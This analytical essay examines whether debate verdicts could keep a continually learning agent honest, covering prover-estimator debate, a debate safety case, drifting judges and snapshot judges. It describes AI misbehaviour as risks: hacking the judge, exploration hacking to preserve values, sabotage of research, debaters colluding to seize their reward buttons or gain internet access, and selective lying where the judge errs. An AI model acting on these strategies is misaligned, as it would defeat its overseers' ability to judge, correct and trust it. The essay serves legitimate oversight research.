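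The agent would also learn which role brings more reward. In the example of the harsh critic, proposers received 0.125 on average and critics received 0.875. Wells and colleagues compare rewards only within each role, so this difference does not affect their training. A temporal-difference learner with one value function would come to value being the critic seven times as highly as being the proposer. If it could choose its own work, it would look for answers to attack and avoid giving any. The proposer's answers would improve only if somebody made the agent answer questions.

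In a continually learning agent, judge hacking might spread to new subjects faster than knowledge does. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of their problems, it hacked the judge sooner, and what it learned about persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. An agent that moved from medicine to law to engineering under one judge would have to learn each subject separately, but could persuade the judge in the same ways in all of them.

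*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that looked for defects in software and revised its own instructions to improve its score from a judge. The score rose because the agent adopted wording that the judge preferred, but its precision in finding defects did not change. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small sample used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set. A persistent agent would keep encountering cases that its judge had never been tuned on.

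The agent would also keep learning long after an experiment like DeepMind's had ended. Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer than judge-only training did, but its reliability still seems to have declined slowly. Such a decline hardly matters if training stops soon after accuracy levels off, though it could matter a great deal over ten years unless the judge also improved.

The researchers also had the advantage of being able to start again. After watching some runs fail, they realized that critics needed a word limit, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model under the new rule. A continually learning agent that had won with long attacks during the failed run would remember that they worked. Its designers would first have to notice the problem, and although they could then restore an earlier snapshot, they would lose everything else the agent had learned since.

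The designers could avoid some of this by never letting the main agent play the critic. They could use a separate critic and restore it to its original state after each debate, so that it never accumulated bad habits. They would lose almost nothing by doing this if Arcadia Alignment is right about fixed critics. But if Kenton and colleagues are right, the proposer will learn to get past a critic that never changes, and the designers will need a second agent that keeps learning how to win.

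## Does the theory of honest debate still hold for an agent that keeps learning?

A critic that keeps learning how to win is useful only if winning continues to depend on being right. The experiments on language models all ended, so they can't show whether it would as learning continues. The case that verdicts could keep an agent honest for years rests on theoretical proofs about ideal debaters and a safety argument that builds on them. Both were written with language models in mind, and the newest version of the theory has had only one small experimental test.

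### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Polynomial" means that doubling the length of the question multiplies the memory needed by at most a fixed factor, such as four or eight. The judge's time is limited in the same way. Without a debate, such a judge can decide only questions in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check directly.

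Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game of 20 moves, with 40 choices at each move. There are about 10³² possible games, far too many to check, but if the debaters play perfectly, they can settle the question with a single game, as in the earlier Go example. If White can force a win, a perfect White player wins whatever Black does, and otherwise a perfect Black player prevents it.

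This proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption too strong. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can tell which one is false. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments with people.

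The standard example is a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The proposer claims that x is prime anyway, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that this is false for at least one range but has to say which. The proposer then divides the range the critic picks into ten more, and so on. If there is only one false claim at the bottom, a critic who guesses for five rounds will find it about once in 100,000 debates, which at six verdicts an hour is one useful verdict every two years.

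Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The proposer becomes a *prover*, which still breaks its claim into subclaims. An *estimator* replaces the critic and only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and bets on whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

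In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which agrees with the fast test. If the prover bets that one of these 90% estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

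The prover's reward in each round is:

reward = ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (z − p)

Here p is the probability that the estimator gave earlier to the claim now being debated. The prover's bet, a, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for no bet. The protocol draws answers to the new subclaims at random, using the estimator's latest probabilities, and z is 1 if those answers support the claim and 0 if they don't. In the last round, a human judgement replaces z. The estimator receives the negative of whatever the prover earns, so it is penalized for giving inconsistent probabilities in different rounds. For example, if the estimator gave the claim 0.3 but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8, a prover that bet "too low" earns half of that round's stake on average. The round number k counts down to zero, which makes the stakes ρ (rho) times larger each round.

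The number ρ also measures how fragile an argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong at the same time, so ρ is 4. The claim that a patient can safely take paracetamol because ten separate checks all came out clear is more fragile, with a ρ of 10. An estimator can give each check a 90% chance of being right and still give a 100% chance that one of them is wrong, as it did with the ten ranges, so an honest prover could lose even though every check was correct.

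If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, honest play earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate. If the prover gives the right answer only half the time, some estimator can limit it to about half that amount, even when the argument is unstable. Instability can therefore make the protocol reject good arguments, but it doesn't make bad ones worthwhile for the prover. With ρ at 4 and d at 5, useful training signals should appear after about 1,000 debates, ignoring constant factors, which would take a week at six verdicts an hour.

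The theorem is less practical than it sounds. The bound on the estimator's computing needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by correcting an estimator step by step against the true answers, a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run. The result is also not yet settled, since their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

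The proof constructs the estimator for a fixed prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover. A brain-like agent that plays both roles can't follow this advice, because every debate changes the values that both roles use. Its designers would need a separate estimator and would have to pause the prover's learning while the estimator trained.

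The last round assumes that the prover can forget the debate. The prover must give the relevant piece of evidence "with no other debate context", so that it can't adjust the evidence to suit the claim it is defending. A language model can forget the debate by starting with an empty input. A brain-like agent would remember it, so its designers would have to save a copy of the agent before the debate and question the copy. That copy would still remember earlier debates, and might guess from them what kind of claim the evidence was for.

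### The case for never stopping the verdicts

The strongest argument for using verdicts as a permanent reward comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the setting it considers, an AI company uses a language-model agent for AI research and fears that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results.

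The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it sends back a research paper. The data centre is then wiped and restarted. The company uses debates to evaluate every action the agent takes, and regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts. A specially trained version of the model also debates the paper repeatedly, and staff use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

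The safety case rests on four claims: training teaches the agent to play the debate game well, an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers, training on verdicts during use keeps the error rate from rising, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues count an agent as honest if its answers are correct, whatever its motives. They don't think anyone could make a strong safety case this way with current techniques, and they present the sketch partly as a list of problems to solve.

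This plan seems to suit a brain-like agent unusually well, because the training never has to stop. But an agent that learns from experience differs from a language model in more ways than how often it is updated, so the four claims still need to be checked one at a time.

### Would the agent learn to play well?

Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with it in *When Debate Fails*. Their prover and estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and debated questions about long reading passages. Stronger models checked the final subclaims. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with the estimator learning in every round and the prover in every fifth.

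Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger version with three billion parameters, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave everything a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou describe this as agents settling into "degenerate strategies", and attribute it to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn. But in their measurements, the prover barely moved away from the model it started as, so it hardly learned any strategy at all. With one billion parameters, it may simply have been too weak to break a claim into relevant parts. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn, but the eight-billion version trained for only 120 rounds,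 which took four days.

The experiment also differed from the theory. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on labels from the stronger models, whereas in the protocol its reward is the negative of the prover's. They didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The results are a fair warning that a proof about incentives doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to follow them. But they are very limited evidence about a capable agent, and the much stronger debaters at Google DeepMind did learn from verdicts under simpler rules.

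A brain-like agent would probably understand the game but might not try honest play often enough to learn that it works. Suppose that mentioning the blood tests in the warfarin debate would now earn 0.8 on average, because critics have started looking for omissions. The agent's value function still estimates 0.4, based on early debates against weaker critics, and leaving the tests out earns 0.75. If the agent always follows its highest-scoring thought, it never mentions the tests, so it never discovers its mistake. If it mentions them in one debate out of a hundred and corrects a tenth of the remaining error each time, it needs 20 tries, or about 2,000 debates, before it scores mentioning the tests above leaving them out. A good world model could shorten this by predicting how the critics would react, but only if the agent considered the question.

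It might also avoid the experiment on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call it *exploration hacking* when a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. In a reply to a reader of *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says he expects brain-like AIs to understand how their own values can change and to prefer keeping their current ones, even if different values would bring more reward. An agent that had come to enjoy outwitting critics could therefore choose not to try being candid. This would take little effort, since it chooses its own thoughts.

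Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests. One is to keep training the estimator against a frozen prover and see whether the prover's reward falls. Another is to have a trusted model attempt the same debates many times, to see how much reward the agent should be able to find. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration. For a continual learner, each result would apply only to the copy of the agent that was tested. The agent might also never settle into a stable strategy, because learning more about medicine keeps giving it new arguments to try.

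### Would good play produce true answers?

Debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary process in which the debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument, and people judge each line of argument to its end. They hope that this process would nearly always reach the truth, and that a debate between good players would reach the same answer by following only one line of argument.

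Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates, but systematic ones would also affect the imaginary process in which people judge every line of argument. If people regularly fail to notice missing drug interactions, they will keep missing them however many arguments they judge. Debaters can also mislead without telling an obvious lie. A prover might use "safe" to mean "unlikely to cause bleeding" in one subclaim and "free of side effects" in another. Prover-estimator debate can't reliably catch this, because people judge only one small piece at the end.

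Buhl and colleagues raise another problem that would probably grow with the agent's experience. Some truths may be knowable only through judgement formed over many examples, and hard to put into a step-by-step argument. A doctor with 30 years of practice may recognise a dangerous infection before being able to explain why. A brain-like agent would gather a lot of this kind of knowledge. The verdicts would train it to give the diagnosis that was easiest to argue for, even if its intuition favoured another. Debating well could then make an experienced agent less accurate than if people simply asked for its opinion.

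### Would the honesty last, and would errors stay harmless?

The claim that the agent will stay honest depends on retraining it before its behaviour can drift far. A brain-like agent meets this condition well because each verdict changes it immediately. But the same learning could make it more capable. Buhl and colleagues warn that a system that improves during use might find ways to do serious damage with fewer bad actions, so fewer errors would be acceptable than at the start.

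In their argument about harmless errors, they treat every error as part of a deliberate plan and ask whether the agent could make enough of them to succeed. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in a 12-hour run and 0.1% of them are bad. If sabotaging the research takes 100 bad actions, the agent makes only ten before the data centre is wiped.

A brain-like agent that remembered its earlier runs could accumulate 100 bad actions after ten runs, or five days of continuous work. To stay below 100 for ten years, it would need an error rate of about one in 730,000. This calculation is pessimistic, since most errors wouldn't contribute to any plan and staff would find and repair some of the damage. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works only if the runs are isolated from each other.

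Their language model can satisfy both claims because it stores its training separately from its experiences. The company can keep the weights that the verdicts have improved and delete the record of what the model did during the run. In a brain-like agent, the same learning process produces both the learned values and the memories. The agent has to keep learning from verdicts to stay honest, but it also has to forget what it did yesterday for its errors to stay harmless. Designers could try to erase particular memories and leave the learned values alone, but they would have to find those memories in a world model they can't read.

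### One agent on both sides

All of this theory assumes that the debaters are real opponents. Under the reward scheme used at Google DeepMind, the proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. If one persistent agent plays both roles and collects both rewards, its total is:

r + (1 − r) = 1

When the same agent plays both proposer and critic, its rewards, r and 1 − r, add up to 1 whichever side wins. Once the agent has learned to expect that total, the temporal-difference error for the debate as a whole is always zero, and the agent learns nothing about arguing from the verdict. To prevent this, the designers have to credit r only to the thoughts the agent had as proposer, and 1 − r only to the thoughts it had as critic.

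Keeping each role's reward separate is easy with a language model, because each role produces its own text. A brain-like agent might defend an answer for one minute, attack it the next, and think about both sides while waiting. Eligibility traces, or any method that sends credit through memories, would then carry the critic's reward back to the proposer's thoughts. The designers could give each role its own traces and value function, or use two copies of the agent that learn separately.

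Even with the credit divided correctly, an agent that plans ahead could notice that the rewards in every debate total 1. It can't increase that total by arguing better, but it can collect more reward by debating more often. Six ten-minute debates give a total reward of 6, while sixty one-minute debates give 60. Subtracting 0.5 from each debater's reward fixes this by making the total for every debate zero, as it already is in prover-estimator debate.

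### What two debaters could both want

Two separate debaters can't both gain by cooperating within the game, because their rewards always sum to 1. If an agreement raises the proposer's reward from r to r + x, it lowers the critic's from 1 − r to 1 − r − x. Taking turns to win doesn't help either, because over 100 debates they share 100 points, and evenly matched debaters who argue as hard as they can would already expect 50 each. Cooperation can benefit both only if they share an interest outside the game.

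An agent with other drives has such interests. Suppose each debater loses 0.1 in curiosity rewards when it spends its time arguing hard. Each then averages 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if both argue hard, and 0.5 if both make only a token effort. Either could do better by arguing hard while the other didn't, and this might be enough to keep them competing. But if they meet every day and remember who last broke an agreement to make only a token effort, they have a reason to keep to it.

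Byrnes is concerned with a much larger shared interest. In February 2023 he published a post titled *Why I'm not working on {debate, RRM, ELK, natural abstractions}*, all approaches to alignment. Two years later, he wrote in *Reward button alignment* that debate seems "much more interesting" to him in this context than it used to. He imagines asking an agent that wants its reward button pressed to design a better alignment method. The agent might produce a convincing plan that doesn't work. To guard against this, the designers would have one copy write the plan and a second copy explain what was wrong with it, and reward whichever was more convincing.

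Byrnes still doesn't expect this to work. Both copies would like to control the buttons themselves, as would an AI judge that had its own button. He thinks they would cooperate to get control of the buttons, and that talking a person into giving them internet access would be easier than solving alignment and explaining the solution. In the simplest version of the choice, each copy averages a reward of 0.5 per debate if it keeps debating and 1 if it controls its own button. If a failed attempt would leave them with nothing, trying has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is above 50%. The constant-sum rule doesn't affect this choice because it only covers rewards inside the debate.

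Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes, proposes reducing the temptation by designing the AI so that its next reward gives it almost all the satisfaction it could ever have. The AI would then have little reason to risk that reward for many more later. In Bostrom's example, rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next reward, and cooperating carries less than 1%. Debate makes this very hard to arrange because evenly matched debaters each lose about half the time, so a debater that obeys the rules already has about a 50% risk of missing its next reward.

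Defenders of debate can reply that training might never lead to such a conspiracy if it starts with debaters that don't collude, because each small step towards collusion lowers the reward of the debater that takes it. A critic that overlooks a flaw loses the debate, and a proposer that suggests tampering with the button gives the critic something to report to the judge. Trial and error would therefore keep discouraging collusion. This is a good answer for a learner that changes only through small, rewarded steps, but it is less reassuring for a brain-like agent, which can work out a plan it has never practised, much as Byrnes's diner finds a new bus route to a favourite restaurant. Such an agent could have a reason to conspire, since a successful conspiracy brings reward for as long as the two debaters stay in control, while reporting the other debater wins only one debate.

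To cooperate, the debaters would still need to trust each other. Buhl and colleagues mention that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do. Continual learning would make this harder, since the copies become less alike as their experiences differ. After a year of working on different cases, a debater would be less sure that its opponent wouldn't report it.

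A benign start could also protect against planned collusion if the agent already had values that ruled it out. Most people who argue for a living want to win, but few of them consider kidnapping the judge. If the agent had learned similar scruples before its first debate, it might keep them, since Byrnes expects it to prefer that its values stay stable. His recipe for making the agent care about the reward button works against this, because it weakens or removes every competing drive. The designers could leave those drives strong, but the verdicts would then have less influence over what the agent wants.

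## What happens when the judge and the agent's knowledge drift apart?

Suppose the agent follows the rules and argues before the same judge for ten years, learning a great deal of medicine as it does. The verdicts could become less useful for three reasons. The agent's arguments may become unlike any that the designers tested the judge on, even if the judge stays the same. The judge's standards may change, so arguments that used to win start to lose. Or the agent may form concepts that the judge lacks, and then it has to translate a true claim into terms the judge understands before it can win with it.

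Nobody has observed any of this in a brain-like agent. The evidence comes from language models acting as judges, small studies of people who grade AI outputs, and arithmetic about learning rates.

### Arguments outside the judge's range

Designers can test a judge on debates whose right answers they know. If it decides 90 out of 100 correctly, they can expect it to be about 90% accurate on similar debates. In its first year, the agent might argue about whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. In its fifth, it might argue about how one patient's gut bacteria alter warfarin's effect, and cite 40 papers that the judge hasn't read. Nobody would know whether the judge was still 90% accurate. This would happen even if the agent never learned to exploit the judge's errors, which the debaters at Google DeepMind did.

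Debate theory doesn't help much with this problem. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that the theory's guarantees apply only once training has stopped changing how the debaters play. A continual learner may never reach that point.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

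P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

D is the debaters' rating for misleading judges, and J is the judge's rating for seeing through them. If the ratings are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of seeing through the debaters. If the debaters' rating is 400 points higher, that chance falls to 9%. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

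On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more able models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. Two other sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, ability made little difference to either role. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ability to make little difference because debate is adversarial, so a more persuasive liar presumably faces a more persuasive opponent. If this held for a continual learner, a fixed judge would not be misled more often just because the debaters became more able.

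However, the researchers only prompted their debaters to win and did not train them. They also estimate that a judge 400 points below the debaters in general ability succeeds 51.7% of the time. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, so this judge has little accuracy above chance to lose by falling further behind.

Designers can look for signs that a judge is scoring debates unlike those people have checked. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measures how many new scores fall outside the range in which people have checked the judge. If people have checked debates that scored between 0.2 and 0.9, and 30% of new debates score above 0.9, the judge's scores need fresh checks. When too many scores fall outside the range and the checked scores near its edges carry little information, the method gives no estimate of how good the answers are. But this test would miss an unfamiliar argument that got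 an ordinary score of 0.7.

### When the judge's standards change

People often discover their standards while applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade a language model's outputs and write criteria for automatic checks. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every name the model extracted from a text to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

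Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria changed in response to whatever the model produced. In debate, the judge sees what the agent produces, so if most answers leave out a minor drug interaction, a judge who used to expect every interaction may start to expect only the important ones. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts changed their criteria after seeing outputs, even when they had written the criteria down beforehand, and that language models did something similar. The paper raises the question of whether such changes are real improvements or reactions to the particular outputs, which a judge who hears the same agent every day would have trouble telling apart.

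Standards can also change overnight, when designers rewrite the judge's instructions or replace the judge. Suppose that leaving out an inconvenient side effect has won 80% of debates. The designers then tell the judge to ask about drug interactions, and the omission wins only 40%. The agent updates its estimate V after each verdict r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of each error that the agent corrects. After n verdicts on this kind of argument, the estimate will on average be:

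V = 0.4 + 0.4 × (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.05, the gap halves after about 14 verdicts (0.95ⁿ = 0.5). If a more candid answer wins 60% of the time, the agent will keep leaving out side effects for about 14 debates after candour has become the better choice. That delay is a little over two hours at six debates an hour, but more than three months for an argument the agent uses once a week.

When the true win rate changes gradually, the estimate lags behind it for as long as the change continues. If the win rate falls by d after every verdict, the estimate eventually falls by d per verdict too. Each correction is α times the gap between the estimate and the true rate, so the gap settles at d/α. For example, if the win rate falls steadily from 80% to 40% over 200 verdicts, d is 0.2 percentage points, and with α at 0.05 the estimate ends up about 4 percentage points too high.

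A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the estimate jump after every lucky win. If each verdict is a win or a loss and the agent wins about half of them, the typical random error is 0.5 × √(α/(2 − α)).

| Learning rate α | Verdicts to close half of a sudden gap | Lag when the win rate falls by 0.002 per verdict | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
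| 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

At a rate of 0.01, most of the error comes from old verdicts that no longer apply, while at 0.2 most of it comes from chance. The best rate for this drift is about 0.04, but if the judge changed ten times more slowly, the best rate would be just under 0.01. The agent doesn't know in advance how fast its judge will change, and a rate that suits a slowly changing judge is too low when a new judge replaces it.

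A brain-like agent can also adapt faster by reading the judge's new instructions. Its world model can then predict that omissions will lose, so it can change its plans before it loses a debate. The 14 verdicts apply to habits it follows without thinking ahead. An agent that studies its judge may therefore notice a change of standards long before its designers do.

After a run of losses, the agent and its designers also have to work out whether the judge has become stricter, the agent's opponents have improved or its own arguments have got worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples and having the judge rescore them at intervals. Since the examples never change, any change in their scores must come from the judge.

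*Causal Judge Evaluation* compares the judge's old and new rankings of a set of old debates using Kendall's tau. Five debates make ten pairs. If the judge now reverses the order of two pairs, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, where 1 would mean no change in order. This works well for an AI judge without a memory, but a human judge may remember the debates and repeat the earlier rulings. The comparison also covers only old debates, so a judge could rank those exactly as before and still judge the agent's latest arguments badly.

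### True claims that need translating

Suppose the agent reads 50,000 patient records and notices a group of people who bleed when they take ordinary doses of paracetamol with warfarin. They share a combination of liver test results, diet, sleep and a dozen other measurements that medicine has no name for. The judge can't read the agent's thoughts, so the agent has to put the idea into words, and the closest it can get is "older patients who don't eat much". The patient under debate belongs to the group but is 50 and eats well. The critic points out that the description doesn't fit, and the agent loses the debate even though its claim is true.

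The agent could give a fuller explanation, but the judge might reject any of the unfamiliar steps it adds. If a true explanation takes ten steps and the judge accepts each with a probability of 95%, the judge accepts the whole argument about 60% of the time (assuming the steps are independent). If a false argument takes two familiar steps and the judge accepts each with a probability of 80%, it succeeds 64% of the time. The false argument wins more often because it is shorter, even though the judge is more likely to accept each step of the true one.

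Over time, such verdicts would train the agent to give whichever answer the judge already had words for. The agent might still know about the unnamed group of patients, but it would seldom be rewarded for mentioning them.

The agent could teach the judge the new concept before the debate. A good expert might do the same, but it would be hard to distinguish this from the guide to medical evidence that the agent sent the judge between debates. A safer test is to have the agent make a prediction, such as naming 20 patients it expects to bleed within a month. If 15 of them do, when doctors would have expected two, the concept is useful even though nobody else understands it. This test isn't possible for every question, and people use debate partly because they sometimes need an answer before the evidence is available.

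### Can the judge improve along with the agent?

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about training only on "a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent". Byrnes replies in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that he doesn't really know what Christiano has in mind, but guesses that it involves AI assistants that help people catch bad behaviour.

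If so, Byrnes concedes that it weakens part of his argument. He expects an agent to move by small steps from not mentioning something borderline to actively hiding what it has done, and leaving out the blood tests would be an early step. He grants that assistants about as capable as the agent might keep it from going too far. But they will still miss some things, so he thinks the agent will learn to avoid being caught, and the assistants may develop the same motive. His objection is about what the agent wants, so Christiano's idea still holds up fairly well as a way to keep verdicts accurate while the agent learns.

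As the judge improves, its standards change, so the agent's estimates will lag behind. This lag is acceptable when the new standards are better, as in the 14 debates where the agent keeps omitting side effects.

Some evidence suggests that standards can improve during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the list of grading criteria grew as training exposed new errors. The additions included a requirement to support claims with evidence and a rule against listing too many things, which is a common way to satisfy a checklist. This helps with errors that show up when somebody compares two answers, but it would not have helped in the warfarin debate if every answer left out the blood tests.

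An AI judge could also improve by switching to each new model as it comes out. This assumes that more capable models are better judges, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some reason to doubt. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to those where the researchers felt confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. For each pair, an AI model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

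The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on other tests. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance. If models improve faster at doing research than at judging it, an AI judge will fall behind the agent even if it gets every upgrade.

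With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The labels also record which proposals the researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them, but probably not half the time on the pairs they were surest about.

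Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only confident preferences, they agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues compared people who had been in separate discussions, so the improvement didn't come just from two people persuading each other. On questions this difficult, a single expert's first verdict would be a very noisy reward, and designers might do better with fewer verdicts from judges who had discussed the case.

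### Copies of the agent as judges

The simplest way to get a judge that shares the agent's vocabulary and stays fixed is to use a saved snapshot of the agent. A snapshot from last week would have nearly all of the agent's concepts, so the agent would have little to translate. If the designers restored the snapshot after each debate, its standards would not change.

The snapshot shares the agent's blind spots. If both believe something false about warfarin, the debate is unlikely to reveal it. The agent also remembers what it found convincing last week, which makes the snapshot an unusually easy judge for it to study. And because the agent keeps learning after the designers save the snapshot, the snapshot may reject an answer that is correct for reasons the agent learned later.

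Designers could replace the snapshot regularly. Engels and colleagues analyse a similar plan, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They find that in games like debate, where judges gain more from general ability than debaters do, several small steps work better than one large one when the gap in ability is wide. But every step has to succeed, because a judge that has gone wrong will approve a successor with the same fault. If each replacement has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all of them have succeeded drops below half after 69 replacements, which is less than six years of monthly snapshots. Weekly replacement narrows each gap but creates four times as many chances to fail, so it helps only if it cuts the chance of each failure to less than a quarter of what it was.

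A human judge could also consult copies of the current agent. This resembles *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018. A person divides a hard question among copies of an AI and combines their answers, and the AI learns to give the combined answer by itself. Copies of the improved AI then help with harder questions.

In the warfarin debate, the judge could ask a copy which common painkillers change warfarin's effect, without mentioning the debate. The copy would name paracetamol, and a second copy could explain that the patient may need extra blood tests. The judge would then rule against the omission that earlier earned 0.75. This remedy closes the knowledge gap more completely than any other, because the copies have everything the agent had learned by the time the designers copied it.

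Asking the copies works only if they answer honestly. They remember debates too, and a copy that has learned to win might recognise the kind of question that decides a debate and answer dishonestly. Asking ten copies would not give ten independent opinions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that language models that evaluate each other's evaluations can become more consistent while moving away from human judgement, for example by increasingly preferring fluent answers to accurate ones. It recommends checking them against people or task results. Copies also can't help much with the unnamed group of patients, because they would understand the concept immediately but have the same trouble explaining it to the judge.

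### Judging old debates again

Teachers who change a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays often re-mark the earlier ones, and Shankar and colleagues recommend something similar for people who grade AI outputs. A debate judge who has learned about paracetamol and warfarin could reread the agent's old debates and reverse the verdicts that rewarded the omission.

In a single estimate that follows the update rule above, a verdict followed by k others has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ, so the correction is that weight times the change in the verdict. If the judge lowers a verdict from 0.75 to 0.25 and the agent has received ten verdicts on that kind of argument since, the correction is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰ × (−0.5), or about −0.015. After 100 more verdicts, it would be nearly zero. Judging old debates again therefore matters most for arguments that the agent rarely uses, because their values still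 depend on verdicts from years ago.

The rest of the agent is harder to correct. Other thoughts gained value because they led to the omission, and the agent may have built new habits on top of them. To undo this, the designers would have to replay the old debate, along with the agent's thoughts at the time, and apply the new verdict. Even if they had recorded those thoughts, the same pattern of activity may now stand for something else, because the agent's world model has changed since then.

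People can also reread only so many debates. An agent that debated non-stop for a year would produce about 52,000 transcripts, and a person spending ten minutes on each would need more than four years of 40-hour weeks. Designers would have to choose a sample or use an AI judge. They could start with the debates on which the old and new judges are most likely to disagree, but those are easy to find only if the designers know what the old judge was missing.

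## Would the agent come to want the truth or the win?

Designers may not know which questions a judge gets wrong, but an agent that argues before the same judge for years has a good chance of finding out. Suppose the judge accepts the truth nine times in ten on 90% of questions. On the other 10%, the judge holds a common misconception and accepts a falsehood eight times in ten. An agent that always tells the truth wins 83% of its verdicts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), while one that says whatever the judge is more likely to accept wins 89% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8).

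An agent that wants the truth and an agent that wants to win give the same answers to nine questions out of ten, so we can't tell them apart by testing them on those questions. They answer differently only on the remaining tenth, and only if the agent that wants to win can tell which questions those are. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the judge holds a misconception about the present question. The truth then wins with probability 0.9 − 0.7q and the falsehood with probability 0.1 + 0.7q, so lying wins more often than telling the truth only if q is above 57%. Because such questions are rare, the agent needs a clue that turns up at least 12 times as often on them as on ordinary ones. A new debater is unlikely to have one, but an agent that remembers a thousand debates with this judge might have several.

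Verdicts discourage indiscriminate lying much more strongly than they encourage selective lying. An agent that always lies wins only 17% of debates, so it gains 66 percentage points by switching to the truth, and only 6 more by learning to lie selectively. This may be why debate training at Google DeepMind overrode the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers. That result is an encouraging sign that verdicts can train an agent out of constant lying, but it is hardly evidence about whether the agent would then learn to lie selectively.

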